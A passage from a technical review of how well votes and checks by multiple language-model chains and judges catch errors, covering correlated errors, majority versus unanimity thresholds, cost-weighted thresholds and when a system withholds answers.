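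Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between repeated chains from one model, but Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found nearly the opposite. They had 28 models accept or reject items in four tasks: checking facts against evidence, maths solutions, programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. When they sampled the same model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation between its verdicts was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority of three such verdicts gave almost no benefit.

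Part of the difference arises because Li and Hai estimate a *latent* correlation, which is higher than the correlation between the verdicts themselves. Their model assumes that each verdict comes from a hidden numerical score, with a cut-off between "accept" and "reject", and the latent correlation is between these scores. For two judges that each accept half of the items, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.41 between verdicts.

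The larger difference is what each study holds fixed. Bay and Yearick fix the question, so the model has a set probability of being right and each chain is an independent draw. Li and Hai fix only whether an item is good or bad, then compare verdicts across many items, some of which a judge nearly always accepts and others it nearly always rejects.

Suppose a judge accepts one flawed solution 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that repeated verdicts on each solution are independent. When verdicts on the two solutions are pooled, one verdict predicts the next well, with a correlation of 0.92. Bay and Yearick found both patterns in a MATH-500 log, where the correlation was 0.0007 with the question fixed and 0.40 when they pooled the questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the same explanation for correlation between samples from one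 model, and reports correlations from 0.53 to 0.97.

Neither result protects a user from a repeated mistake. Ten independent verdicts on the first solution would all wrongly accept it 82% of the time. Someone facing a new question doesn't know whether the model usually gets it right, so the pooled correlation is the better guide to how much a second sample adds. The near-zero figure rules out only dependence between runs beyond what comes from the same model answering the same question.

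### Panels of different models

Replacing repeated samples with different models should help if those models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people was used as the right answer.

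The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. The majority got 72.0% right, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent voters with the same kinds of errors, and their majority got about 94% right. On two similar tests, the majority did worse than the best model, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

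All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. They all chose the right label on 290 pairs, so 9.1% of unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli puts the rate for independent voters at about 0.02%.

Several obvious remedies failed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered it to 1.93. The three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies. Weighting the models by measured accuracy raised the majority's score on the main test by only 0.2 points.

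The sentence pairs were partly chosen because people disagreed about them, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings that the models share. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, based on ten people per item. That comparison favours people, because the answer key is the most common label among the same 100 people, so they can never all be wrong at once.

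*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Three other models also beat the vote. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some of that agreement would occur by chance because there were only three wrong options.

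Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of about 75%, so it was better than picking a model at random. They also write that the models collectively know the answer, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is no evidence of collective knowledge.

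### Different prompts for the same model

An easier way to seek variety is to give one model several different prompts. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems attempt 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system took a vote over eight chains from gpt-oss-120b. With the standard prompt for every chain, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

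Nitarach then mixed in prompts that told the model to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it. Two mixes scored 40, and an equal mix of all four prompts scored 38. When all eight chains used a single alternative prompt, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. The alternatives were probably a little weaker than the standard prompt, which would offset any benefit from variety. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by about eight problems, far more than any change of prompt did.

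The results don't establish Nitarach's conclusion that more variety makes the vote worse. Each mix ran only once, and all three scores lie within one standard deviation of the average, so they show only that any benefit from variety was too small to detect.

The paper's explanation for the failure, that errors were already negatively correlated, rests on a faulty calculation. For each problem, it estimates the correlation from the number of right chains, $v$, using $\hat p = v/N$ as the model's accuracy. The formula then simplifies to a constant:

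$$\hat\rho = \frac{\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Any problem with eight chains, at least one of them right and at least one wrong, gives an estimate of −0.143 whatever the chains contain, which is why all 19 of the paper's estimates are negative. A new prompt can help the vote only if it changes the most common answer on some problem, and these prompts apparently seldom did.

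### When the checker makes the solver's mistake

A checker that tends to make the same errors as the solver is worse than its average error rate suggests, because it fails on the chains it needs to catch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this on medical questions about images. Six models judged the same wrong answers, including some of their own, with no indication of which model had produced each one. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers and how easy each error was to accept.

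The problem is milder when the solver and checker are different but similar models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 12 models as both solvers and checkers. Checkers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models produced more similar distributions of solutions. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker from another model family.

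There is less evidence at the level of single steps. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of wrong steps in its own solutions. But all three models they compared caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. Some of Gemini's difficulty may therefore arise because a strong model's mistakes are subtle.

### The votes a checker can change

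Shu tested replacing one voter with a checker. Seven chains answer a question, and each counts as a vote for "right" or "wrong" according to the answer key. The checker's verdict, scored the same way, then replaces one of the votes. Shu averaged the results over all seven possible replacements. This procedure can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key, but it isolates the effect of one verdict.

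One vote can change the majority only if the panel splits four to three. When five or more chains agree, the checker cannot change the result, no matter how good it is or how correlated the votes are.

Consider the close cases. If three chains are right, the majority is wrong. The checker corrects it if its verdict is right and it replaces one of the four wrong votes, which happens in four of the seven choices. If four chains are right, the checker spoils a correct majority if its verdict is wrong and it replaces one of the four right votes. The average change in accuracy on close cases is therefore

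$$G = \frac{4}{7}\big[q_3 a_3 - q_4(1-a_4)\big],$$

where $q_3$ and $q_4$ are the shares of close cases with three and four right chains, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ are the checker's accuracies on them.

In Shu's main experiment, gpt-4o-mini wrote the chains for hard MATH-500 problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the checker. Of 570 panels, 59 were close, 33 with three right chains and 26 with four. The checker was right on 93.9% of the 33 and 76.9% of the 26. This gives

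$$\frac{4}{7}\big[0.559 \times 0.939 - 0.441 \times 0.231\big] = 0.242,$$

a gain of 24.2 percentage points on the close cases.

The formula has a simpler form. The checker's overall accuracy on close cases is $A = q_3a_3 + q_4a_4$, so

$$G = \frac{4}{7}(A - q_4).$$

$q_4$ is the share of close cases that the panel's majority already gets right, so the checker helps exactly when it is more accurate than the majority on those cases. The table gives these accuracies for all four of Shu's experiments. The last column shows the change averaged over all panels, close or not.

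| Chains; checker | Close cases | Panel right on close cases | Checker right overall | Checker right on close cases | Change on close cases | Change over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini; DeepSeek-V4-Flash (maths) | 59 of 570 | 44% | 86% | 86% | +24.2 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash; gpt-4o-mini (maths) | 51 of 380 | 75% | 63% | 55% | −11.2 | −1.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code; gpt-4.1-mini (code) | 14 of 248 | 79% | 87% | 36% | −24.5 | −1.4 |
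| doubao-1-5-lite; gpt-5.4 (code) | 36 of 240 | 67% | 99% | 97% | +17.5 | +2.6 |

Swapping the two models in the maths experiment turned the gain into a loss of 11.2 points, so a checker from a different company does not guarantee improvement. After the swap, the weaker model was correcting the stronger one, and on close cases it was right less often than the majority vote it could overturn.

The third experiment shows most clearly why overall accuracy can mislead. Across all the programming tasks, gpt-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time, about as often as a single chain from the panel. On the close cases it was right only 36% of the time. It was mostly right where the panel was already nearly unanimous, so its vote couldn't change the result. The 14 close cases come from only nine tasks, so the 24.5-point loss is a rough estimate.

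Random errors would have done much less damage. Shu flipped a strong checker's correct verdicts at random until its overall accuracy matched the panel's, and the checker still gained 11.5 points on close cases. Real checkers tend to err on the questions that also divide the panel, partly because those questions are hard. For instance, an extra chain from gpt-4o-mini was right 65% of the time overall but 44% of the time on the close cases in the main experiment, and adding it changed nothing on average. A majority vote over 17 extra chains was no more accurate than one chain. The filter that Ling and colleagues tested also did worse on close questions, which suggests that evaluations of step checkers should report error rates on those questions separately.

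Shu repeated the maths analysis with ordinary answer voting, in which the checker contributes an answer and the most common answer wins. One substitution can then change the result if the leading answer is ahead by at most two votes. On such questions, the strong checker still gained 15.0 points in the main experiment. With the models swapped, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to a statistically insignificant 0.9. A weak checker's wrong answer is usually one that no chain has given, so it rarely puts a rival answer in the lead, whereas a wrong verdict in an approve-or-reject vote always counts against the right side. The large losses are therefore a danger for systems that count approvals and rejections, but Shu's data don't establish that danger for ordinary answer votes.

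### When unanimous agreement is weak evidence

If all the voters might share a fault, their agreement may come from that fault rather than from a correct answer. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the consequences for police line-ups. In their example, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In one line-up in a hundred, something makes the suspect stand out, and each witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

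Suppose that half of all suspects are guilty and 1% of line-ups are biased. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is 94%. It falls to 88% with five unanimous witnesses and 59% with ten, and no number of them brings it to 95%. Ten witnesses seldom agree in a fair line-up, even when the suspect is guilty, so their agreement mostly indicates that the line-up was biased.

The same calculation applies to repeated checks of a solution. Let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are sound, and let each check pass a sound solution with probability $a$. Suppose a share $h$ of the flawed solutions contain an error that the checker can never see, so they always pass. The other flawed solutions pass each check with probability $b$. If the checks are otherwise independent, the probability that a solution is sound after $r$ approvals and no objections is

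$$\frac{\pi a^r}{\pi a^r + (1-\pi)\big[(1-h)\,b^r + h\big]}.$$

The table uses $\pi = 0.5$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.3$.

| Approvals, with no objections | No invisible errors ($h = 0$) | Errors invisible in 5% of flawed solutions ($h = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% |

By the fifth check, the checker has objected to nearly all the visible errors. Further checks occasionally reject a sound solution but never one with an invisible error, so the solutions that pass become less likely to be sound. If the checker never objected to a sound solution, that probability would level off at about 95% instead of falling.

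Extra agreement therefore lowers confidence if the fault produces unanimity more often than a sound case does, and otherwise just stops raising it. Li and Hai reach a related result for panels whose errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. None of the experiments with language models shows confidence falling as unanimous votes accumulate. In Kohli's data, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't, so unanimity was still a good sign, but it didn't make the answer nearly certain.

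Gunn and colleagues also give an example of a shared fault in the computer. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent runs should all pass a composite number with probability at most $2^{-128}$. But a single flipped bit in the computer's memory could make the program pass every number. They estimate this chance at about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ over a month, which is more than $2^{80}$ times larger. Repeating the test can't lower the risk below this level, but error-correcting memory can.

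### What reduces shared errors

Choosing models from different families is the usual advice, and it has a smaller effect than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both do so at the rate

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

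If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs within a family and across families, among 15 open models. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made the result slightly worse. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A user choosing a second checker should therefore consider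 its accuracy before who made it.

Measured differences between models seem to be a better guide to shared errors than company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed responses in pairs, as a file-compression program would, because two responses with common patterns take up less space together than two unrelated ones. They then subtracted the part of the similarity that response length and character frequency would explain.

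Tieman and Markou found that models further apart on the compression measure were less likely to share wrong answers on all ten benchmarks they tested, none of which had supplied the prompts. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. Under majority vote, panels of five models chosen to be far apart gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels, and slightly more right ones. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning had no such benefit once they held the compression measure fixed. The panels voted on final answers, and the study did not test checkers of reasoning steps.

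When a panel includes many models from one family, changing how votes are counted can help. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a panel of 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On a set of misleading questions, all five agreed on the wrong answer. The remedy is to take a vote within each family, then give each family one vote. This would have helped Kohli's panel little, because it included at most two models per family and models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company.

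Another approach is to give the checker information that the solver lacked, which can work even when the same model does both jobs. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, lists several sources of such information. The checker can compare finished attempts and investigate where they disagree, look up a source for a doubtful claim, or recompute a figure. It can also follow checklists that people wrote after earlier failures, which may include requirements that every attempt missed.

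*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves that if critics of one type cannot detect a certain share of errors, at least that share remains no matter how many of those critics take part. Only a change in the evidence, the tools or the kind of critic can remove those errors.

Few experiments compare the two options directly, but their results agree with this. Ma and Zhang gained more by having a model write programs than by sampling more chains from it, and Barkallah and colleagues found more errors in research proofs by breaking them into modules than by repeating an ordinary check. Both comparisons kept the same model and changed only the way of working.

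Users can also look for shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give two checkers a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens is a minimum for how often the checkers accept the same false claim. The test misses cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one. It therefore revealed only a small part of the errors shared by the checkers in the study that contradicted themselves least.

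## Choosing between majority and unanimity, and when to give no answer

The comparison between majority and unanimity treated accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one as equally harmful. In practice, one error is often much worse than the other. A journal that accepts a flawed proof may have to retract it, while someone looking for promising ideas loses little by reading a bad one. How many approvals to require depends on how harmful each error is, what share of the items are bad, and how often the checkers make each error.

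### How many approvals to require

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this choice in the 1980s for organisations that screen projects. A committee of $N$ members accepts a project if at least $t$ of them approve it. They called the unanimous case, $t = N$, a hierarchy because it works like a chain of managers who must each sign off. They called the case $t = 1$, where any member can accept a project alone, a polyarchy. With a higher $t$, the committee accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

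Li and Hai apply this model to panels of language models. They combine the costs and the mix of items in one number:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{cost of a false acceptance}}{\text{cost of a false rejection}} \times \frac{\text{share of bad items}}{\text{share of good items}}.$$

Let $G_t$ and $B_t$ be the shares of good and bad items that get at least $t$ approvals. The best threshold $t$ minimizes the loss $(1-G_t) + \kappa B_t$.

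Suppose that five independent checkers each approve good items 80% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. Raising the threshold from $t$ to $t+1$ changes the decision only on items with exactly $t$ approvals. This lowers the loss if $\kappa$ is greater than the probability that a good item gets exactly $t$ approvals divided by the probability that a bad one does:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.25}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.75}\right)^{5-t}.$$

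The ratio is 0.19 at $t = 2$, 2.3 at $t = 3$ and 28 at $t = 4$, and these values are the boundaries in the table.

| Approvals required | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Best when $\kappa$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 76% | below 0.016 |
| 2 | 99% | 37% | 0.016 to 0.19 |
| 3 (majority) | 94% | 10% | 0.19 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.6% | 2.3 to 28 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 33% | 0.1% | above 28 |

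If half of the items are bad and both errors are equally serious, $\kappa$ is 1 and a majority vote is best. If one item in five is bad and a false acceptance is ten times as serious as a false rejection, $\kappa$ is 2.5 and requiring four approvals is slightly better than requiring three. If four items in five are bad and the errors keep that same ratio, $\kappa$ is 40 and the user should require unanimity. A user should therefore be stricter on hard questions, where more of the chains are flawed, even if the relative seriousness of the two errors stays the same.

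A rough estimate of $\kappa$ is usually enough, because requiring four approvals remains the best rule over a twelvefold range of $\kappa$. Near a value where the best rule changes, the two neighbouring rules also perform about equally well. At $\kappa = 2.5$, for example, the loss is 0.32 with three approvals and 0.30 with four, but 0.67 with five.

When all five checkers approve an item, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of $3.2^5$, or about 336. If $\kappa$ is higher than that, it is better to reject every item, even those that all five checkers approve.

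Much stricter rules are best when checkers are lenient. The proof checker in the earlier example passed 97% of sound solutions and 70% of flawed ones. With five such checkers, the same formula shows that unanimity is best once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.37, and a majority is best only when $\kappa$ is between about 0.002 and 0.03. Rejecting a solution if any checker objects can therefore be right even for someone who minds false rejections more than false acceptances, if the checkers miss most errors and rarely reject sound solutions.

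### What choosing by cost gains

Li and Hai tested this on 174,384 votes they collected from 28 models on the four screening tasks described earlier. They estimated each model's approval rates from half the items. For panels of three to nine voters and five values of $\kappa$ between 0.25 and 4, they chose the threshold with the lowest predicted loss and measured the actual loss on the other half.

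| How the threshold is chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent votes | 52.50 |
| By cost, with measured correlations | 50.77 |

For comparison, a user who ignored the votes, accepting everything when $\kappa$ was below 1 and rejecting everything otherwise, would have had an average loss of 75. Majority voting reduced that loss by about 15 points, and the best method reduced it by about 24.

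Choosing the threshold by expected loss accounted for 82% of the improvement over majority voting, and it requires only two approval rates per model. Modelling correlation as well requires an estimate for every pair of models. It changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but lowered the loss by only another 1.73 points, so many of those changes must have been between rules that did about equally well.

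Choosing the threshold reduced the loss by only 2% when the panel consisted of repeated verdicts from one model, compared with 20% when it included different models. When a model nearly always repeats its verdict, its three votes are almost always unanimous, and every threshold gives the same decision on a unanimous vote.

These checkers were weaker than they could have been because each model replied with a single word, without reasoning first. Many of the small ones did little better than chance on maths and code. The items used to choose the threshold came from the same tests as those used to measure the loss. A user with a new kind of question would need labelled examples of it to estimate the approval rates.

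### How correlation changes the best threshold

Five independent checkers who each approve 25% of bad items all approve the same one with probability $0.25^5$, or 0.1%. Suppose instead that half of the bad items look plausible, so that each checker approves them 45% of the time, and the other half are obviously bad, so that each checker approves them 5% of the time. The average is still 25%. But all five now approve a bad item with probability

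$$\frac{0.45^5 + 0.05^5}{2} = 0.92\%,$$

about nine times as often. The fifth power grows so steeply that the plausible items add far more unanimous approvals than the obvious ones take away. Li and Hai prove that in their model, the false acceptance rate under unanimity always rises with the correlation between votes on bad items.

Correlation weakens the other rules too, so it isn't by itself a reason to give up on unanimity. In this example, a majority of five accepts 20% of bad items instead of 10%. Suppose the good items also vary, with each checker approving half of them 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. Unanimity is then the best rule when $\kappa$ exceeds 4.6, instead of 28. At $\kappa = 10$, a user should require four approvals out of five from independent checkers but all five from these correlated ones, because four approvals from correlated checkers are much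 weaker evidence that an item is good.

### Accuracy among answered questions and the answer rate

A threshold can also decide whether a system answers a question at all. The system may return the leading answer only if it has a minimum share of the votes, or only if all the chains agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, analyse such rules using two measures besides the share of all questions answered correctly. One is the answer rate, which they call yield. The other is accuracy among answered questions, which they call trust:

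$$\text{accuracy among answered} = \frac{\text{right answers given}}{\text{all answers given}}.$$

Multiplying the accuracy on answered questions by the answer rate gives the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. They prove that requiring more votes never raises this share or the answer rate. A stricter threshold can only withhold answers, so any benefit must come from withholding wrong ones.

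Accuracy among answered questions and answer rate are each easy to inflate when reported alone. A system may reach 100% accuracy by answering only the easiest question on a test, and it can always reach a 100% answer rate by guessing. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of prompts that let a model decline factual questions, also treats neither measure as sufficient alone.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* reports both measures for its step-certifying system. The table converts them into counts of answers, pooled over three runs on the same problems.

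| Test | Answer everything | Answer only if certified | Accuracy among answered | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 169 right, 131 wrong | 92 right, 13 wrong, 195 withheld | 87.6% | 0.65 |
| AIME 2025 | 44 right, 46 wrong | 18 right, 1 wrong, 71 withheld | 94.7% | 0.58 |
| 100 problems from MATH-500 | 290 right, 10 wrong | 256 right, 4 wrong, 40 withheld | 98.5% | 5.7 |

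Certification was least useful on MATH-500, even though accuracy among answered questions and the answer rate were both highest there. The model was already right 97% of the time, so the system withheld nearly six right answers for each wrong one. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least six times as much harm as a missing right one. On GPQA and AIME, certification is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does somewhat less harm than a missing right one.

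Another way to report error rate and answer rate is to fix one and give the other. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for models that check their own answers to multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it compared the self-check with a confidence score based on the average log-probability of the tokens. At an answer rate of 80%, using the self-check instead of the confidence score lowered Qwen-7B's error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. With the error rate limited to 10%, it raised the answer rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The second result sounds far more impressive, but both come from the same change in how the answers were ranked.

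The self-check did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 39.5% with the self-check and 37.5% with the total log-probability of the answer, which needs no second call to the model. TinyLlama-1.1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did worse with the self-check than with the average log-probability.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a condition under which a stricter confidence threshold can't raise the error rate among the answers a system still gives. The newly withheld answers must be wrong at least as often as those that remain. Confidence only has to rank answers roughly correctly, so a system can meet the condition even if "90% confident" doesn't mean right 90% of the time. The condition fails if a model is most confident in its misconceptions, because withholding its least confident answers then removes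 the better ones.

### Which answers a vote share withholds

A vote share can be a poor measure of confidence, as questions A and B from the section on answer votes show. On both, 35% of the chains are right, but the wrong chains scatter across different answers on A and all give the same answer on B. Suppose a system samples 51 chains and answers only if more than half of them agree. On A, the right answer gets a majority only 1.4% of the time, so the system nearly always gives no answer, even though a plain vote would usually be right. On B, the system returns the shared wrong answer 98.6% of the time.

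Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the pull toward one wrong answer "deceptiveness" and the tendency of answers to scatter "bewilderment". Requiring a minimum vote share withholds answers to bewildering questions but allows answers to very deceptive ones, so it works best when a model's errors mostly scatter.

Errors in mental arithmetic may be of this kind. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B each question 50 times and told it not to show its working. Requiring more agreement raised accuracy among answered questions from 61% to 88% for multiplication and from 48% to 65% for longer expressions with several operations. In both tests, a plain vote was no more accurate than a single run, so all of the gain came from withholding answers that too few runs agreed on.

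They also had Llama-3-8B extract three facts from 500 reports on heart patients. The last column of the table follows from their theorem. For mitral regurgitation, the share of all cases answered correctly can't exceed the plain vote's 74%. If 93% of the answers given are right, the system therefore answers at most 74/93, or 80%, of the cases.

| Fact to extract | Single run | Plain vote | Strict vote, accuracy among answered | Highest possible answer rate |
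|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blood the heart pumps out per beat | 94% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Severity of mitral stenosis (a narrowed valve) | 85% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Severity of mitral regurgitation (a leaking valve) | 70% | 74% | 93% | 80% |

For mitral regurgitation, a person would have to read at least a fifth of the reports. That could be worthwhile for a hospital building a database, which would otherwise have to read every report or accept that a quarter of the entries are wrong.

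Deceptive questions remain a problem even when the votes come from different models. In Liu's data, four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. The most common answer was right on 45.8% of the questions, so even if all four models had agreed on every one of those, only 76% of their unanimous answers would have been right. Models of this kind usually score far higher on MMLU-Pro, so some of the shared errors may come from how the experiment extracted or graded answers. On the two AIME tests, the four models never all agreed on a wrong answer.

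### Unanimity becomes stricter with every chain

As the number of chains grows, some disagreement becomes nearly certain even when the majority is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, study this for questions with two options and $N$ independent voters, each right with probability $p$ above one half. They call it "visible dissent" when each side has at least two votes. Its probability is

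$$1 - (1-p)^{N-1}\big[Np + (1-p)\big] - p^{N-1}\big[N(1-p) + p\big],$$

which subtracts the chance that at most one voter is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees visible dissent in 61% of cases. A user who treats any such split as a warning would therefore distrust most of these answers for no good reason.

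Both the reliability of the majority and the chance of visible dissent approach 100% as voters join, and which of them gets there faster depends on $p$. A majority is most likely to be wrong by having only about half of the voters wrong. There are roughly $2^N$ ways to choose which half, and each has probability $p^{N/2}(1-p)^{N/2}$. The chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to

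$$\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^N.$$

The chance that every voter is right is $p^N$. Allowing for one dissenter multiplies this by a factor that grows only in proportion to $N$, which doesn't affect the comparison for large panels. The two chances shrink at the same rate when

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)} = p \;\Rightarrow\; 4(1-p) = p \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.8.$$

When $p$ is below 0.8, near-unanimous panels become rare faster than wrong majorities do as the panel grows, so in a large enough panel visible dissent is more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 14 voters at $p = 0.7$ and with six at $p = 0.6$. It never happens when $p$ is 0.8 or higher.

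More votes still make the majority more reliable at $p = 0.6$, so Sasahara and colleagues don't offer 0.8 as a point to stop sampling. They note that the formula is exact for repeated chains on one question with two possible answers, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. But $p$ varies from question to question, so a user can't substitute a model's benchmark score for it.

A narrow split is still a reason for caution. With 14 voters at $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after a vote of eight to six.

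So "all chains agree" is a different test for each number of chains. The table gives the chance that all chains agree when one answer is much more likely than any other.

| Chance that a chain gives the leading answer | 8 chains agree | 30 chains agree | 64 chains agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 74% | 53% |
| 95% | 66% | 21% | 4% |
| 90% | 43% | 4% | 0.1% |

The same figures apply if the leading answer is wrong. Requiring more chains to agree removes answers that the model gives inconsistently, but it keeps most of those it gives 99% of the time, including wrong ones.

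*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* tested unanimity votes with Qwen3-14B on 100 questions from GPQA. Requiring eight chains to agree, as in the earlier cost comparison, gave 35 answers, 29 of them right. Requiring 19 chains to agree gave 28 answers, 23 of them right, and requiring 30 gave 21 answers, 19 of them right. Going from eight chains to 30 raised accuracy among answered questions from 82.9% to 90.5%, but it withheld ten more right answers and only four more wrong ones. The stricter vote is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least two and a half times as much harm as withholding a right one.

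How blank replies were counted mattered even more. About one chain in eight produced no readable answer, usually because it was empty, and the figures above count these as dissent. If blanks are ignored instead, unanimity among the original eight chains gives 57 answers, of which 47 are right. Accuracy among answered questions is almost unchanged at 82.5%, and the answer rate is 22 points higher. Counting blanks as dissent mostly withheld answers to questions where a chain had failed for reasons other than disagreement.

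A minimum vote share is easier to interpret than unanimity when the number of chains, $N$, may change. As $N$ grows, requiring 80% agreement gets closer to testing whether the model gives the leading answer with probability at least 0.8, while requiring full agreement eventually withholds nearly every answer.

### Withholding when the steps fail

Ling and colleagues answer "unknown" when no chain passes its step checks. This rule has the opposite problem, because it becomes more lenient as the number of chains grows. Suppose the model can't solve a question and all its chains are flawed, and the checker passes a flawed chain 16% of the time, as on GSM8K in their data. If the chains pass independently, the chance that at least one passes is 41% with three chains, 83% with ten and 99.9% with 40. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the rule is a polyarchy over chains, since one passing chain is enough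 for the system to answer.

Requiring a minimum number of surviving chains helps. If at least three of the ten chains must pass, the system answers the unsolvable question at most 21% of the time, and less often if the three must also agree. Without such a minimum, a lone survivor counts as a unanimous vote. Similarly, in the GPQA experiment with 30 chains, two of the 41 "unanimous" results rested on only three and four chains when only readable answers counted. Requiring at least five left 39 answers and raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.9%, though with so few questions, this means only that one of the two removed answers was wrong.

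A system may withhold an answer without having found an error in it. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, 195 GPQA attempts gave no answer, and in 112 of them the program failed to finish, usually because it stalled. On AIME, the program failed to finish in 69 of the 71 attempts without an answer. In a separate test with a different configuration, 88 of 100 attempts finished, but 67 of those never reached a judge, mostly because the model didn't write the solution in the required format. Fixing such faults might raise the answer rate without making the checks more lenient.

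Certified answers were more often right when the system had added no assumptions. It certified 54 answers this way, and 52 were right. It certified another 51 only after adding an assumption, such as a choice of physical units, and 40 of those were right. A stricter user could keep only the first group, which would give an accuracy of 96.3% and an answer rate of 18%.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A GPT model that reviewed the 105 certified chains without the answer key accepted only 71 and rejected 25 that ended in the right answer. It may have been wrong about some of these, since it saw shortened chains and no person checked its verdicts. But a system that withholds answers to give only well-founded ones should also report how many of its chains are valid.

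### Combining agreement with the content of the chains

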